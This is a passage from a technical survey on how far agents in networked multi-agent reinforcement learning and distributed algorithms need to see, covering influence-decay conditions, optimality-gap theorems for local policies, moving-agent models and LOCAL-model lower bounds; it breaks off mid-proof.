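The proof compares two starting points that are identical within κ hops of agent i. Each agent has a bound on how much its state probabilities can differ between the two cases, which starts at 0 for agents within κ hops and at 1 for the rest. At each step, an agent's new bound is a weighted sum of the old bounds in its neighbourhood, with the entries in its row as weights. These weights add up to at most ρ, so the largest bound in the network is multiplied by at most ρ every step, which makes the update a contraction. Agent i's bound stays at 0 for κ steps and is at most ρᵗ at any later time t. Adding up the possible differences in reward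 gives a total difference of at most ρ^(κ+1) × R/(1 − ρ).

Suppose a signal's entry for itself is 0.5 and its entry for each neighbour is 0.2. In a row of signals, each has at most two neighbours, so the largest sum is 0.9 and the test passes. On a street grid, each inner signal has four neighbours and a sum of 1.3, so the test fails even though no single influence is stronger.

The condition also improves the discounted result, because the decay rate becomes γρ instead of γ. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, the factor falls to 1% after about 40 hops rather than 458.

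Influence can fade even in systems that fail the test. Qu, Lin and colleagues generated 100 random lines of ten agents, calculated the differences in value exactly, and found that exponential fading was common. With random transition probabilities, the row sums nearly always exceed 1, so almost all of these systems would have failed the test. The eight-agent line from the earlier experiment also fails it. A middle agent's row there adds up to 1.2, with 0.2 from its neighbour's state and 1 from its own action. But if the agent always chooses action 1, the influence from its own action is never active.

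### Separating the policy from the environment

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, takes account of the policies that agents actually follow. A change in one agent's state can affect another's next state directly through the environment. It can also change some agent's choice of action, which then affects the next state. The paper measures these routes with three matrices:

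- Eˢ contains the largest shift that a change in each agent's state can cause in each agent's next state while all actions stay the same.
- Eᵃ contains the largest shift that a change in each agent's action can cause while all states stay the same.
- Π contains the largest shift in each agent's choice of action when one agent's state changes.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the combined influence is at most H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ. The term EᵃΠ is small if the policies hardly react to the states, even when actions have a strong effect.

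The first example has two agents with two states and two actions each. Agent 1's next state is independent of everything, and agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. A test that ignores the policy must cover the worst case, in which agent 1's action depends entirely on its state, so it gives an influence of 1. But if agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other, its state changes the probabilities for agent 2's next state by only 0.1, which is the value H gives.

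Smoothing the policy can't weaken influence that doesn't pass through actions. Chakraborty and colleagues show this with two agents that copy each other's states whatever actions they take, so a difference between their states swaps back and forth forever.

The paper also replaces the row-sum condition with a weaker one, which requires the spectral radius of H to be below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of H's eigenvalues, and it determines how quickly repeated multiplication by H eventually makes numbers grow or shrink. For two agents that copy each other, it is exactly 1, so the condition fails.

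In the first copying example, however, the spectral radius is 0 even if agent 1's action depends entirely on its state, because agent 2 passes nothing on. The example is a good reason to include the policy in the matrix, but it does not show what the spectral radius adds. Chakraborty and colleagues use another example, discussed below, to show that.

### Keeping influence local by acting at random

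Since H depends on the policies, a designer can reduce influence by choosing policies that react less to changes in state. With a softmax policy, the designer can do this by raising one parameter, the temperature τ. The agent gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest score, and raising the temperature makes its choice closer to random. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if a change in one agent's state moves the scores by at most L, the action probabilities shift by at most L/(2τ).

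A signal might score the road with the longer queue 1 and the other road −1. Swapping the queues would change each score by 2, so L is 2.

| Temperature | Longer queue gets the green | Shift in the choice when the queues swap | Upper bound L/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% of the time | 0.76 | 1 |
| 4 | 62% of the time | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 cuts the signal's reaction by about two-thirds, but the signal then gives the green light to the shorter queue 38% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest temperature that passes the test with some margin. The designer can then accept the loss, or lower the temperature in stages and widen κ to compensate. If the environment's direct effects have a spectral radius of 1 or more, as with the two agents that copy each other, no temperature is high enough to pass the test.

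Keeping the bound on the spectral radius below 1 takes a lot of randomness when many agents depend on one. In another of the paper's examples, a hub reacts to the states of all the other agents, and they all copy its action. The bound is below 1 only if the temperature τ is greater than (n − 1)L/2. With 100 agents and L = 2, τ must be above 99. No single agent can then shift the hub's choice by more than about 1%, so the hub couldn't respond quickly to one agent's emergency.

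All these calculations assume that agents keep to the policies used to build the matrix, which a hostile agent need not do.

### A chain that passes the test

To show what the spectral radius adds, Chakraborty and colleagues use two agents with this matrix, in which each row lists the influences on one agent:

| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On agent 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| On agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

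The matrix fails the row-sum test because its second row adds up to 1.2, but it passes the spectral test because both eigenvalues are 0.6. The paper concludes that ignoring everything beyond κ = 10 leaves an error below 1%, but that estimate omits the constant. The remaining terms of the series add up to 0.12, and the error falls below 0.01 only at κ = 16. Since the two agents are one hop apart, κ is effectively a number of time steps here, so the example shows little about distance.

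A longer chain is a better test of how influence changes with distance. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose each agent influences its own next state and the next agent's by 0.6 each, and no agent influences earlier ones. The matrix then has 0.6 on the diagonal and just below it. Every eigenvalue is 0.6 however long the chain is, so the matrix always passes the spectral test.

A disturbance of size 1 at the first agent keeps 60% of its size there at each step, so its total over time is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5. At each step, the first agent also passes 60% of the amount present to the second, where the total over time is again 2.5 times what arrives. Each agent's total is therefore 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 times the previous agent's, and the bound d hops downstream is 2.5 × 1.5ᵈ.

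| Hops downstream | Bound on total influence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 144 |
| 20 | 8,313 |

The bound grows with distance although the spectral radius is 0.6. Such growth is a familiar concern in vehicle platoons, where a small change in speed can grow from one vehicle to the next. If each agent influences itself by b and the next agent by a, the bound is multiplied by a/(1 − b) at each hop. This factor is below 1 exactly when a + b is below 1. So on a long chain of this kind, the bound fades with distance only if the chain passes the older row-sum test.

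Because the matrix contains worst cases, a growing bound doesn't prove that the true influence grows. But on some chains that pass the spectral test, the true influence doesn't fade at all. In one such chain, the first agent draws a new state at random at each step, and every other agent copies the agent before it. The spectral radius is 0, the best possible result, yet a change at the first agent reaches the last at full strength.

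The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues is still correct. In any finite chain, a disturbance eventually leaves at the far end, and from then on the bound shrinks. The theorem accounts for the time before that with a constant that multiplies the exponential term. The proof shows that one constant works for all the policies under consideration and all times, but not for all network sizes. For the chain with entries of 0.6, a decay rate of 0.7 per step requires a constant of about 70 trillion with 20 agents, and each added agent makes the constant nearly six times larger.

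A designer who tests a small network before building a larger one can't assume that the same κ will work at every size just because the spectral radius is 0.6 at every size. For influence on a single agent's value, the same κ is guaranteed to work if the row sums stay below some fixed number under 1. The designer can apply this row-sum test to H, which keeps the advantage of taking the policy into account. Discounting also helps. At γ = 0.9, the theorem of Qu and colleagues guarantees that influence on value shrinks by at least 10% per hop, while the bound from the matrix still grows by 17% per hop, so the older theorem is more useful here.

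The paper's guarantee for improving policies also depends on the number of agents, which multiplies the truncation error. The guarantee relies on value estimates that agents can't, in general, calculate from local information, but they can calculate the bound on influence locally by exchanging messages for κ rounds.

### Fading influence and good policies

All of these results describe what happens under given policies. An agent can use them to estimate the value of its current policy from nearby information, and the estimate may be accurate even if the policy is bad.

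Agents that learn from accurate estimates can still end at a bad policy. Suppose two neighbours each choose left or right without observing anything. They earn 10 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. If both currently choose right, either one alone would lower their average earnings by choosing left slightly more often. They are at a stationary point worth a tenth of the optimum, even though no distant agent affects what they earn.

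Fading influence doesn't make the best policy easy to find either. Qu, Lin and colleagues describe a network in which each agent picks a colour and earns 1 if none of its neighbours has the same colour. The highest possible average reward is 1 exactly when the graph has a colouring in which all neighbours differ. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard with three or more colours, so finding the best policy is too. They present this as evidence that influence doesn't fade in some average-reward problems, but in their example influence stops after one hop. The policies ignore the states, so under any given policy an agent's value depends only on the starting states and actions of itself and its immediate neighbours.

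Even the best local policy may earn far less reward than a fully informed one, and theorems about the optimality gap address this loss. On the street with the reversible lane, for example, tomorrow's traffic doesn't depend on today's traffic or on the signals' actions, so the influence matrix is all zeros and the street passes both the row-sum test and the spectral test. Yet signals that can't observe the detector at the far end still lose half of the achievable reward.

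## Theorems on what agents lose by seeing only their neighbours

Bounding the optimality gap requires showing that the best fully informed policy hardly depends on distant states. The usual proof turns that policy into a local one by replacing distant states with default values. Suppose we have the best fully informed policy for the ten traffic signals, and each signal can see two hops. Signal 4 takes the action this policy gives for the real queues at signals 2 to 6 and empty queues everywhere else. The other signals do the same with their own views. The result is a local policy, and the best local policy must be at least as good, so the gap is at most the performance lost by using default values.

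They do little harm if the best policy would nearly always choose the same action given the true queues. This condition is hard to prove because nobody knows the best policy for a large network in advance.

### The first bounds for networks

In an early paper, *Exploiting Fast Decaying and Locality in Multi-Agent MDP with Tree Dependence Structure* (2019), each agent has two states and two actions, reacts only to its own state, and belongs to a tree on which influence runs one way. The standard is easier to meet because the goal is a policy close to the best one in which agents react only to their own states, and the paper does not compare it with a fully informed policy.

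*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) gives the first bound on the gap itself for network Markov decision processes. In its model, each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. The agents also earn a bonus for acting at random, equal to the entropy of their choices times a weight the designer sets. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely.

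The theorem requires a discount factor γ below 0.8, and each row of the influence matrix must sum to less than 1/2, whereas the Dobrushin row-sum test only requires a sum below 1. The entropy weight must also be large. With two actions per agent and γ = 0.5, it must be at least 109 times the largest reward.

Under these conditions, some local policy with a κ-hop view has a gap of at most

(4 − 3γ)/(4 − 5γ) × 1/(κ + 1)^p

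as a share of the largest possible total reward. The exponent p is 0 if the entropy weight is at its minimum, so the bound doesn't shrink at all. It reaches 1 if the designer doubles the weight and every row adds up to at most 1/4. With p = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound falls below 10% at κ = 16 and below 1% at κ = 166.

The best policy is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues base their proof on how policies improve. They start from a policy in which each agent reacts less to other agents the further away they are, and show that one step of improvement produces another policy with the same property. Repeated improvement leads to the best policy, so the best policy has the property too. They then replace the states of agents more than κ hops away with default values, one at a time, and add up the resulting shifts in the agent's choice. The total is at most 1/(2(κ + 1)^p).

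The entropy bonus makes this result much weaker than it looks. The objective averages the agents' rewards but sums their bonuses, so the bonus dominates even more in a large network. For ten agents with two actions each, the paper's bounds imply that the best policy chooses every action with a probability between 49.96% and 50.04%. At γ = 0.5, the ten agents could therefore observe nothing, toss fair coins and lose less than 0.1% of the largest possible reward, though the paper doesn't point this out. The guarantee of 10% for a view of sixteen hops adds nothing in this case.

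Zhang and colleagues believe that the limit on γ comes only from their method of proof, but that some limits on the entropy weight and the row sums are hard to avoid. They report that their learning algorithm works well in simulations outside the range of the theorem. The algorithm is guaranteed to end near the global optimum, whereas earlier ones were guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, but this requires an entropy weight almost seven times larger still.

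In linear systems with quadratic costs, the gap was already known to shrink exponentially as agents see further, and Zhang and colleagues leave open why their rate is slower. In 2026, Faizal and colleagues proved an exponential rate for network Markov decision processes, under a condition on a Dobrushin-type matrix that limits how influence spreads. Their model also lets an agent's next state depend on its neighbours' actions, as it does in traffic. If each extra hop halves the bound, going from 10% to 1% takes four more hops, compared with 150 at the slower rate.

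On a street with a reversible lane, the gap stays at half until agents can see to the far end, so no theorem of this kind can cover such streets at every length. Zhang and colleagues exclude them by assuming that an agent's reward does not depend on its neighbours' actions.

A local policy can also do well when the group is very large and its agents are similar. *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that the best local policy falls short of the best policy overall by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N for N agents, if the discount factor is small enough. Making the group a hundred times larger cuts this bound to a tenth, but the result gives no reason to expect a small loss in a group of ten.

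### Tasks with a fixed end

Schmidt and Cui prove that in tasks that end at time T, a (T − t)-hop view is enough for an agent at time t. The proof assumes that every agent reacts only to its immediate neighbours, so an agent's own rewards over the remaining steps depend only on states within T − t hops.

That reasoning is sound for evaluating a given policy. But the best policy for a team may react to more distant agents, and an agent's action also affects its neighbours' rewards.

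A city with a great many separate ten-signal streets shows the problem. Each street has a reversible lane and a detector at signal 1, and the task lasts two steps. In the first step, every signal chooses a direction, and signal 1 earns 100 if its choice matches the traffic. In the second step, the directions take effect and each jam costs 100. The theorem would make a two-hop view enough at the start. Yet, as on the single street, any view of eight hops or fewer loses at least half of the achievable reward. (Because every street has its own detector, this loss doesn't vanish as the city grows.)

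Schmidt and Cui also give a result for agents that keep the same k-hop view throughout. Let α be the largest shift that a change in one nearby state can cause in an agent's next state, and Δ the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If αΔ² is below 1, the loss shrinks exponentially with k. This requires α to be below 25% on a row and below about 6% on a street grid. As before, the proof sets distant states to a fixed value and follows only one agent's own rewards. In the city of separate streets, a signal's next state is the direction it chose, so α is 0 and the condition holds, but agents with an eight-hop view still lose half.

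Both results fail there because neighbouring signals need to agree, and signals that can't see the detector can't find out what the others will do. Agents whose choices have to fit together avoid this problem if they can all share what they see.

### Agents that move

DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, build such sharing into a model of moving agents, such as warehouse robots or drones. Each agent has a location and moves a distance of at most 1 per step. No agent affects another's movement. Each earns a reward that depends on its own state and action, and any two agents within a distance R of each other earn an additional reward or penalty. A collision is therefore a penalty and does not stop anyone. (R is a distance here, not a reward.)

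Agents can see and talk to each other within a distance V, which is larger than R. They also pass messages along, so two agents belong to the same communication group if a chain of agents links them with no gap longer than V. The members of a group know each other's current states and choose their actions together.

The difference between V and R gives agents time to react. Suppose R is 1 and V is 21. Agents in different groups are more than 21 apart, and two agents heading straight for each other close the distance by 2 per step. After ten steps, they are still more than 1 apart, so they can't have affected each other's rewards. In general, agents in different groups can't affect each other's rewards for c steps, where c is (V − R)/2 rounded down.

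This accounts for agents that enter from outside the view, which a graph based on current observations omits. A new agent can still appear at any time, but never close enough to have an immediate effect.

DeWeese and Qu give three policies that groups can follow. The table shows their guarantees at γ = 0.9 and R = 1, as shares of the largest possible value, which the team would get by earning its largest possible reward at every step.

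| Policy | How each group plans | Largest loss at V = 21 | V needed for a 10% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam | As if no other agents existed | 628% | 101 |
| Cutoff | As if agents that leave the group never return | 345% | 89 |
| First-step finite-horizon | Up to c steps ahead, then takes the first action and plans again | 63% | 57 |

Since rewards can be negative, the worst conceivable loss is 200%, so the first two guarantees are empty at V = 21.

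The 63% comes from the formula 2γ^(c+1), and its proof is short:

1. For the next c steps, agents in different groups can't affect each other's rewards. The best plan over that period for all agents together is therefore just the best plan for each group, and the groups can find it separately.
2. A plan that ignores rewards after step c gives up at most γ^(c+1) of the largest possible value, because that is all the weight those rewards have.
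3. The agents take only the first action of each plan and then make a new one. Replanning can cost at most the same amount again.

At c = 10, γ^(c+1) is 31%, and twice that is 63%. For the doubled figure to fall below 10%, c must be 28 and V must be 57.

The amalgam and cutoff policies look further ahead, but their assumptions can fail whenever the groups change, and the proof has to allow for a loss each time. This makes their bounds 10 and 5.5 times as large at γ = 0.9. The first-step policy's better guarantee doesn't mean it behaves better, however. With V = 21, it looks ten steps ahead, so a robot whose goal is fifteen steps away has no reason to set off. The guarantee still holds because discounting cuts the value of rewards that far ahead to 21% of the maximum. DeWeese and Qu leave the first-step policy out of their simulations.

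### A loss that no policy can avoid

DeWeese and Qu also prove that the general guarantee can't be improved much. They construct a task with two agents that start out of each other's view. The first has to choose one of two paths immediately, while the second follows a fixed route from one of two starting places. Which path is safe depends on where the second agent started, and the other path leads to a permanent collision.

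A fully informed policy always picks the safe path. Without full information, the first agent must choose with the same probabilities in both cases, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong path at least half the time. The collision begins no later than c + 2 steps after the choice, so the loss is at least half of γ^(c+2). At γ = 0.9 and c = 10, this bound is 14% of the largest possible value. Memory wouldn't help, since the agents have never met.

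With R = 0, no policy can guarantee a loss below 10% in every task if the view is 27 or less. The first-step policy guarantees this with a view of 56, so the smallest view that suffices for the best possible policy is above 27 and at most 56.

A view that long may not be very local. In a warehouse 100 steps across, ten robots with V = 57 would usually form a single group, which would make their policy fully informed. Small groups save computation. DeWeese and Qu ran eight agents with V = 3 in one simulation, and no group had more than three members, so planning for three agents was enough. The best fully informed policy for all eight was too large to compute, so nobody knows how much the agents lost by seeing only their neighbours.

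The chains also let an agent learn about things farther away than V, so V is not a radius of observation in the ordinary sense. Ten signals in a row, each in contact with the next, would form one group, and signal 10 would learn what the detector at signal 1 shows. DeWeese and Qu leave to future work the case of agents that act only on what is within their own view.

### Agents that forget each other

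Losses in simulations can be far smaller than the guarantees allow. In one task, two agents start 24 steps to the left and 25 steps to the right of a target. Each earns 100 for reaching it, loses 500 for every step it spends within 20 of the other, and loses 2 for each step away from the target. With γ = 0.9, the best fully informed policy earns 8.85 by having the closer agent go first and the other follow at a distance. The amalgam policy earns 6.74 with a view of 25, 8.26 with a view of 35 and the full 8.85 with a view of 45, although the agents start 49 steps apart, farther than any of these views. For a view of 45, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below about 51,000.

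The cutoff policy earns −5.38 with a view of 25. When the agents meet, each group plans as if stepping out of view would permanently remove the risk of a collision. The agents step back, lose sight of each other, head for the target and meet again. DeWeese and Qu call this "penalty jittering".

The simplest example has five squares in a row. Staying in the leftmost square gives a reward of 200 per step, staying in the rightmost gives 50, and two agents in the same square incur a penalty of 500. One agent starts in the leftmost square and the other in the middle. They can see one square ahead, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

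The best fully informed policy keeps the first agent where it is, which is worth 2,000. The second walks two squares to the right and stays there, which adds 405, for a total of 2,405. Under both the amalgam and the cutoff policy, the second agent behaves differently:

1. It sees nobody, so it walks left towards the 200.
2. In the next square, it sees that the leftmost square is occupied. The best joint plan now sends it to the rightmost square, so it steps right.
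3. The first agent is out of view again, and the policy has no memory. The second agent turns back towards the 200, and the cycle repeats forever.

The second agent never earns anything, so the total is 2,000. The loss is 17% of the joint value and everything the second agent could have earned.

Jittering occurs only when agents are penalised for being close. If they are rewarded for it instead, an agent that leaves and forgets the others has even less reason to return, so the typical failure is losing a partner. In another simulation, two agents walk up parallel columns and earn rewards for staying together, but can leave for a larger reward at the sides. The amalgam policy sends them apart to collect it, and they never rejoin because neither remembers the other. The cutoff policy does better because it assumes that any separation is permanent and so keeps them together.

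### Remembering agents out of view

The obvious remedy is for agents to remember those they have met. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) lets agents plan with a larger radius than they can see. Before the task starts, a computer works out how agents should act if they could see that far. During the task, each agent keeps estimates of the current positions of agents it has met, shares them within its group, and acts as if they were observations.

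On the five squares, memory helps only if the planning radius is large enough. With a radius of 1 or 2, the total is still 2,000. With a radius of 3, the second agent walks further right before it turns back, and the total rises to 2,070. With a radius of 4, it reaches the rightmost square and stays, for a total of 2,328. The remaining shortfall of 77 arises because the agent first walks towards a square it didn't know was occupied.

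DeWeese and Qu compare memory with the older policies in several other tasks, including the target and the parallel columns (with slightly different rewards):

| Task | View | Fully informed | Amalgam | Cutoff | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | 25 | 8.85 | 6.74 | −5.38 | 6.74 |
| Shared target, shorter view | 20.5 | 8.85 | −1,087.97 | −1,087.97 | −201.96 |
| Obstacle with room to pass | 5 | 73.50 | 70.93 | 0 | 70.93 |
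| Obstacle with no room to pass | 5 | 73.50 | 0 | 0 | 70.59 |
| Parallel columns | 2 | 464.44 | 202.00 | 400.00 | 464.44 |
| Round trip away from a partner | 5 | 200 | 10 | 140 | 200 |

Memory prevents the agent from getting stuck at the obstacle and brings separated partners back together, but it can't reveal an agent that nobody has met. With a view of 20.5, the two agents approaching the target don't see each other until they are already incurring the penalty, so memory only stops them from repeating the mistake.

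In the parallel columns and the round trip, the agents start in view of each other and nothing is random, so an agent with a large enough planning radius can work out where every other agent is at all times. DeWeese and Qu conclude that the policy here approaches the fully informed optimum as the planning radius and planning horizon grow, no matter how short the agents' view is. If movements are partly random, estimates of where unseen agents are become less accurate with every step, and this argument no longer works.

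The general guarantee is weaker with memory than without it. The loss still shrinks exponentially with V, but the constant is much larger. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a team reward of at most 1 per step, a 10% guarantee needs V = 133, compared with 57 for the first-step policy. The theorem covers every way of filling in the unseen agents, including placing them at random, so good memory does not improve the bound. A second version also covers agents that block each other's movement, but its bound grows with the number of agents.

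### What short views leave unproved

Many real robots have a short view that their designers can't extend. The exponential rates are of little use for these robots, as DeWeese and Qu acknowledge. At V = R + 1, the buffer c is 0, and the first-step guarantee at γ = 0.9 allows a loss of 180% of the largest possible value. The task with two paths shows that no good guarantee can cover every task, so a useful theorem for short views would have to assume more about the task.

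The simulations don't settle the matter either, because they test particular policies and not the best local one. With the shared target and a view of 20.5, the policy with memory ends at −201.96. Under a much simpler rule, which the paper doesn't consider, an agent to the right of the target stays put and one to the left walks to the target. The agents never come within 20 of each other, and the first arrives after 24 steps. This rule earns 7.98, or 90% of the fully informed optimum, without either agent ever seeing the other. On the five squares, a rule that always moves an agent to the right from the middle square and beyond earns the full 2,405.

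These rules suit one starting position and would do badly from others. For example, an agent that always walks right would get only 50 even if the leftmost square were empty. Still, the rules show that much of the loss in the simulations comes from the policies rather than the short view. Nobody has an efficient general method for finding the best local policy at a given short view, or for computing how much worse it does than the best fully informed policy.

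## Proofs that some joint tasks need distant information

For some tasks, computer scientists can prove that no local rule works. Their proofs use the LOCAL model, in which r rounds of messages give each agent an r-hop view: everything that the agents within r hops started with, and the links among them. Each agent starts with its own identifier, any input, and usually the total number of agents, n. In the randomized version, it also has private random numbers.

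These agents are limited only by how far they can see, so if a proof shows that they cannot do a task, their limited view is the only reason, as Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer point out in *Local Computation* (2010). The proof also applies to every weaker kind of agent.

### Two channels on a long row

Suppose radio transmitters stand in a row, and each must pick one of two channels so that no two neighbours share a channel. Mathematicians call this two-colouring a path. Each constraint involves only two neighbours, so any mistake is visible from one hop away. But there are only two solutions, because one transmitter's channel determines all the others. Two transmitters must match if they are an even number of hops apart and differ if they are an odd number apart.

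Take any rule that uses an r-hop view, and a row of at least 3r + 4 transmitters.

1. Let u be the first transmitter and v the one 2r + 2 hops away. Exactly one transmitter between them, x, is outside both views. The distance is even, so u and v must match.
2. Move x to the far end of the row and close the gap. The row still has the same transmitters, and u and v have exactly the same views as before, so the rule gives them the same channels as before.
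3. They are now 2r + 1 hops apart, so they must differ. The rule fails on at least one of the two rows.

On a row of 1,000 transmitters, this rules out every view of 332 hops or fewer. Rozhoň's *Invitation to Local Algorithms* (2024) gives a similar argument for rings, where the view must reach about a quarter of the way round. A rule that makes random choices still fails at least half the time on one of the two rows, because the probability that u and v match is the same in both.

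The proof rules out a perfect result, but not a nearly perfect one. Suppose some transmitters act as landmarks, between 50 and 100 hops apart. Each landmark takes channel 1, and the transmitters to its right alternate channels until the next landmark. Only a landmark and the transmitter immediately to its left can clash, so at most 2% of neighbouring pairs do. Each transmitter needs to see only as far as the nearest landmark on its left. Local observation is therefore nearly enough when the reward is the share of pairs without a clash, but not when a single clash makes the whole assignment fail.

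### A third channel

With three channels, a transmitter can always find one that neither of its two neighbours uses, and it rarely needs to see far. Rozhoň describes a simple method for a ring of n transmitters. Each transmitter flips a coin and takes channel 1 if it gets heads and both neighbours get tails. The transmitters after it alternate between channels 2 and 3 until the next one on channel 1. Long stretches without channel 1 are rare, so seeing on the order of log n hops is nearly always enough.

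A faster method, due to Cole and Vishkin in 1986, treats the identifiers as colours and shrinks them. Suppose the identifiers are 64 bits long.

1. Each transmitter compares its identifier with that of the next one clockwise and finds a position where the two differ. Its new colour consists of that position and its own bit there, which leaves 64 × 2 = 128 possible colours.
2. Neighbours still have different colours. If they picked different positions, the colours differ for that reason. If they picked the same position, their bits there differ.
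3. Three more rounds cut the 128 colours to 14, then 8, then 6.
4. The transmitters with colour 6 switch to one of the first three colours that neither neighbour has. Those with colour 5 do the same in the next round, and those with colour 4 in the one after.

Seven rounds are enough for a ring of up to 18 billion billion transmitters.

The number of shrinking rounds grows in proportion to log* n, which is how many times the base-2 logarithm must be taken, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For 65,536 the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* is 4. *Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* (2015) notes that log* n is at most 5 for every n below 10¹⁹⁷²⁸.

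Still, log* n has no upper limit, and Nathan Linial proved in 1992 that the number of rounds any method needs must grow with it. Laurinharju and Suomela (2014), in *Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy*, give a short proof that a deterministic method needs at least ½ log* n − 1 rounds. They start with a rule that reads k consecutive identifiers and uses c colours. From it they build a rule that reads one identifier fewer and outputs the set of all colours the old rule could give across the possible values of the missing identifier. There are at most 2ᶜ such sets. Neighbours always get different sets, because otherwise the old rule would give two neighbours the same colour for some choice of identifiers.

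Repeating this step gives a rule that uses only an agent's own identifier. Such a rule needs n colours, since any two agents might be neighbours. Starting from three colours, it takes about log* n exponentials to reach n, so the original rule must have used about that many identifiers.

For a ring of a million agents, the bound is only two rounds. It matters in principle because no fixed radius works for every size. Balliu, Casagrande and colleagues (2025), in *New Hardness Results for the LOCAL Model via a Simple Self-Reduction*, note that a bound of the same order holds for randomized methods. (Experimenters have also set colouring tasks for people and for language models.)

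### How far different tasks reach

| Task | Network | Hops needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring with one colour more than the largest number of neighbours | Few neighbours per agent | Order log* n |
| Maximal matching: pair up neighbours until no two unpaired agents are adjacent | Few neighbours per agent | Order log* n |
| Maximal independent set: choose coordinators so that no two are adjacent and every other agent is next to one | Any | Between order log n / log log n and order log n |
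| Consensus and leader election | Any | Order of the diameter, the largest distance between two agents |
| Two-colouring | Path | Order of the path's length |

These distances fall into separate classes. Rozhoň sets out a theorem about tasks whose mistakes are visible locally, in networks where the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. Any such task that takes less than order log n rounds takes either a constant number of rounds, about log* n rounds, or, with randomness, between order log log n and roughly the fourth power of log log n.

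Choosing coordinators takes longer when agents can have many neighbours. In the standard method, from 1986, each agent draws a random number in every round. If an agent's number is higher than all its neighbours' numbers, it becomes a coordinator, and both it and its neighbours drop out. This takes on the order of log n rounds for n agents. Khoury and Schild (2026), in *No Truly Sublogarithmic-Round Algorithm for Distributed MIS in the LOCAL Model*, prove that no method can do much better, even if it only has to succeed with some fixed probability.

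Their hard network consists of large groups whose members are all adjacent to each other. Each group borders D others, where D is on the order of log n, and a random half or so of the possible links between bordering groups exist. In one round of the 1986 method, only about one group in D gets a coordinator, so a typical group loses about one of its D bordering groups, and the method takes about D rounds to finish. The difficult part was showing that cleverer methods can't finish much sooner. The AI model GPT-6 supplied the key simplifying idea, derived the final bound and wrote a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

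*Round Elimination via Self-Reduction* (2025), also by Khoury and Schild, gives a lower bound of order √(log n) for maximal matching in general networks. The best known upper bound that depends only on n is of order log n.

Consensus requires information from much further away. Each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and all must output the same value, which must be the input of at least one of them. *A Simple Lower Bound for Set Agreement in Dynamic Networks* (Fraigniaud, Nguyen and Paz, 2025) sets out the standard proof. Suppose the agents decide after r rounds, and no agent's input reaches everyone by then. Start with all inputs at 0, so everyone must output 0, and change the inputs to 1 one at a time. After each change, at least one agent sees the same information as before and gives the same output, and the others have to agree with it. When all the inputs are 1, everyone therefore still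 outputs 0, which is no agent's input, so r rounds are not enough.

Consensus takes long enough for at least one agent's input to reach everyone, even if all the agents have a complete map of the network. In a row of ten traffic signals, this takes five rounds, with the input starting at signal 5 or 6. *A Topological Perspective on Distributed Network Algorithms* (2019) proves that if up to k different outputs are acceptable, the agents need exactly enough rounds for some k agents' inputs to spread until every agent has at least one of them. With two outputs allowed, the ten signals need only two rounds, because each is within two hops of signal 3 or signal 8.

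In leader election, exactly one agent must declare itself the leader. *The Complexity of Leader Election* (2018) cites a general lower bound on the order of D rounds for networks whose diameter D is at least three. In *Deterministic Leader Election Takes Θ(D + log n) Bit Rounds* (2016), Casteigts, Métivier and colleagues come close to this bound with a method that uses constant-size messages and takes on the order of D + log n rounds, where n is the number of agents.

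### When an approximate answer will do

Accepting a worse answer can reduce how far an agent needs to see, but not always by much. Suppose a network operator wants a monitor on at least one end of every link, using as few monitors as possible. The agents with monitors form a vertex cover. Finding the smallest vertex cover takes order n rounds, where n is the number of agents, as Davies-Peck notes in *Distributed Approximate Maximum Matching and Minimum Vertex Cover via Generalized Graph Decomposition* (2026).

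Kuhn and colleagues prove that when agents see only k hops away, there are networks on which every rule uses at least cΔ^(1/(k+1))/k times as many monitors as needed, where c is a constant and Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If c were 1 and Δ were a million, this factor would be 1,000 for k = 1, 50 for k = 2 and 2 for k = 5. Lower bounds like this rely on agents that need to act differently but have views that look alike.

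The view must therefore extend at least on the order of √(log n / log log n) hops for the factor to stay constant as the network grows. Davies-Peck shows that order log n / (log log n)² hops is enough for any factor above 2, so the true requirement lies between these two bounds.

Such networks must contain agents with very many neighbours. *A simple local 3-approximation algorithm for vertex cover* (2008) gives an algorithm that finds a vertex cover at most three times the smallest possible size. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to Δ, the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and doesn't depend on the size of the network. If each agent has at most four neighbours, as on a street grid, agents can achieve that factor of 3 by seeing only a fixed distance.

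### Half of the optimum on random networks

A fixed view can also fail on typical networks. *Limits of local algorithms over sparse random graphs* (Gamarnik and Sudan, 2013) studies networks in which every agent has d neighbours chosen at random. The aim is to activate as many agents as possible without activating any two that are neighbours, as when transmitters share one channel. For large d, the largest such set contains a fraction of about 2(ln d)/d of all agents.

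Hatami, Lovász and Szegedy conjectured that local rules with private random numbers could get arbitrarily close to this optimum, given a wide enough fixed view. Gamarnik and Sudan refute this by proving that no such rule exceeds about 85% of the optimum when d is large. *Local algorithms for independent sets are half-optimal* (Rahman and Virág, 2014) lowers the limit to 50%, which known local rules reach.

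Gamarnik and Sudan's proof compares two runs of the same rule:

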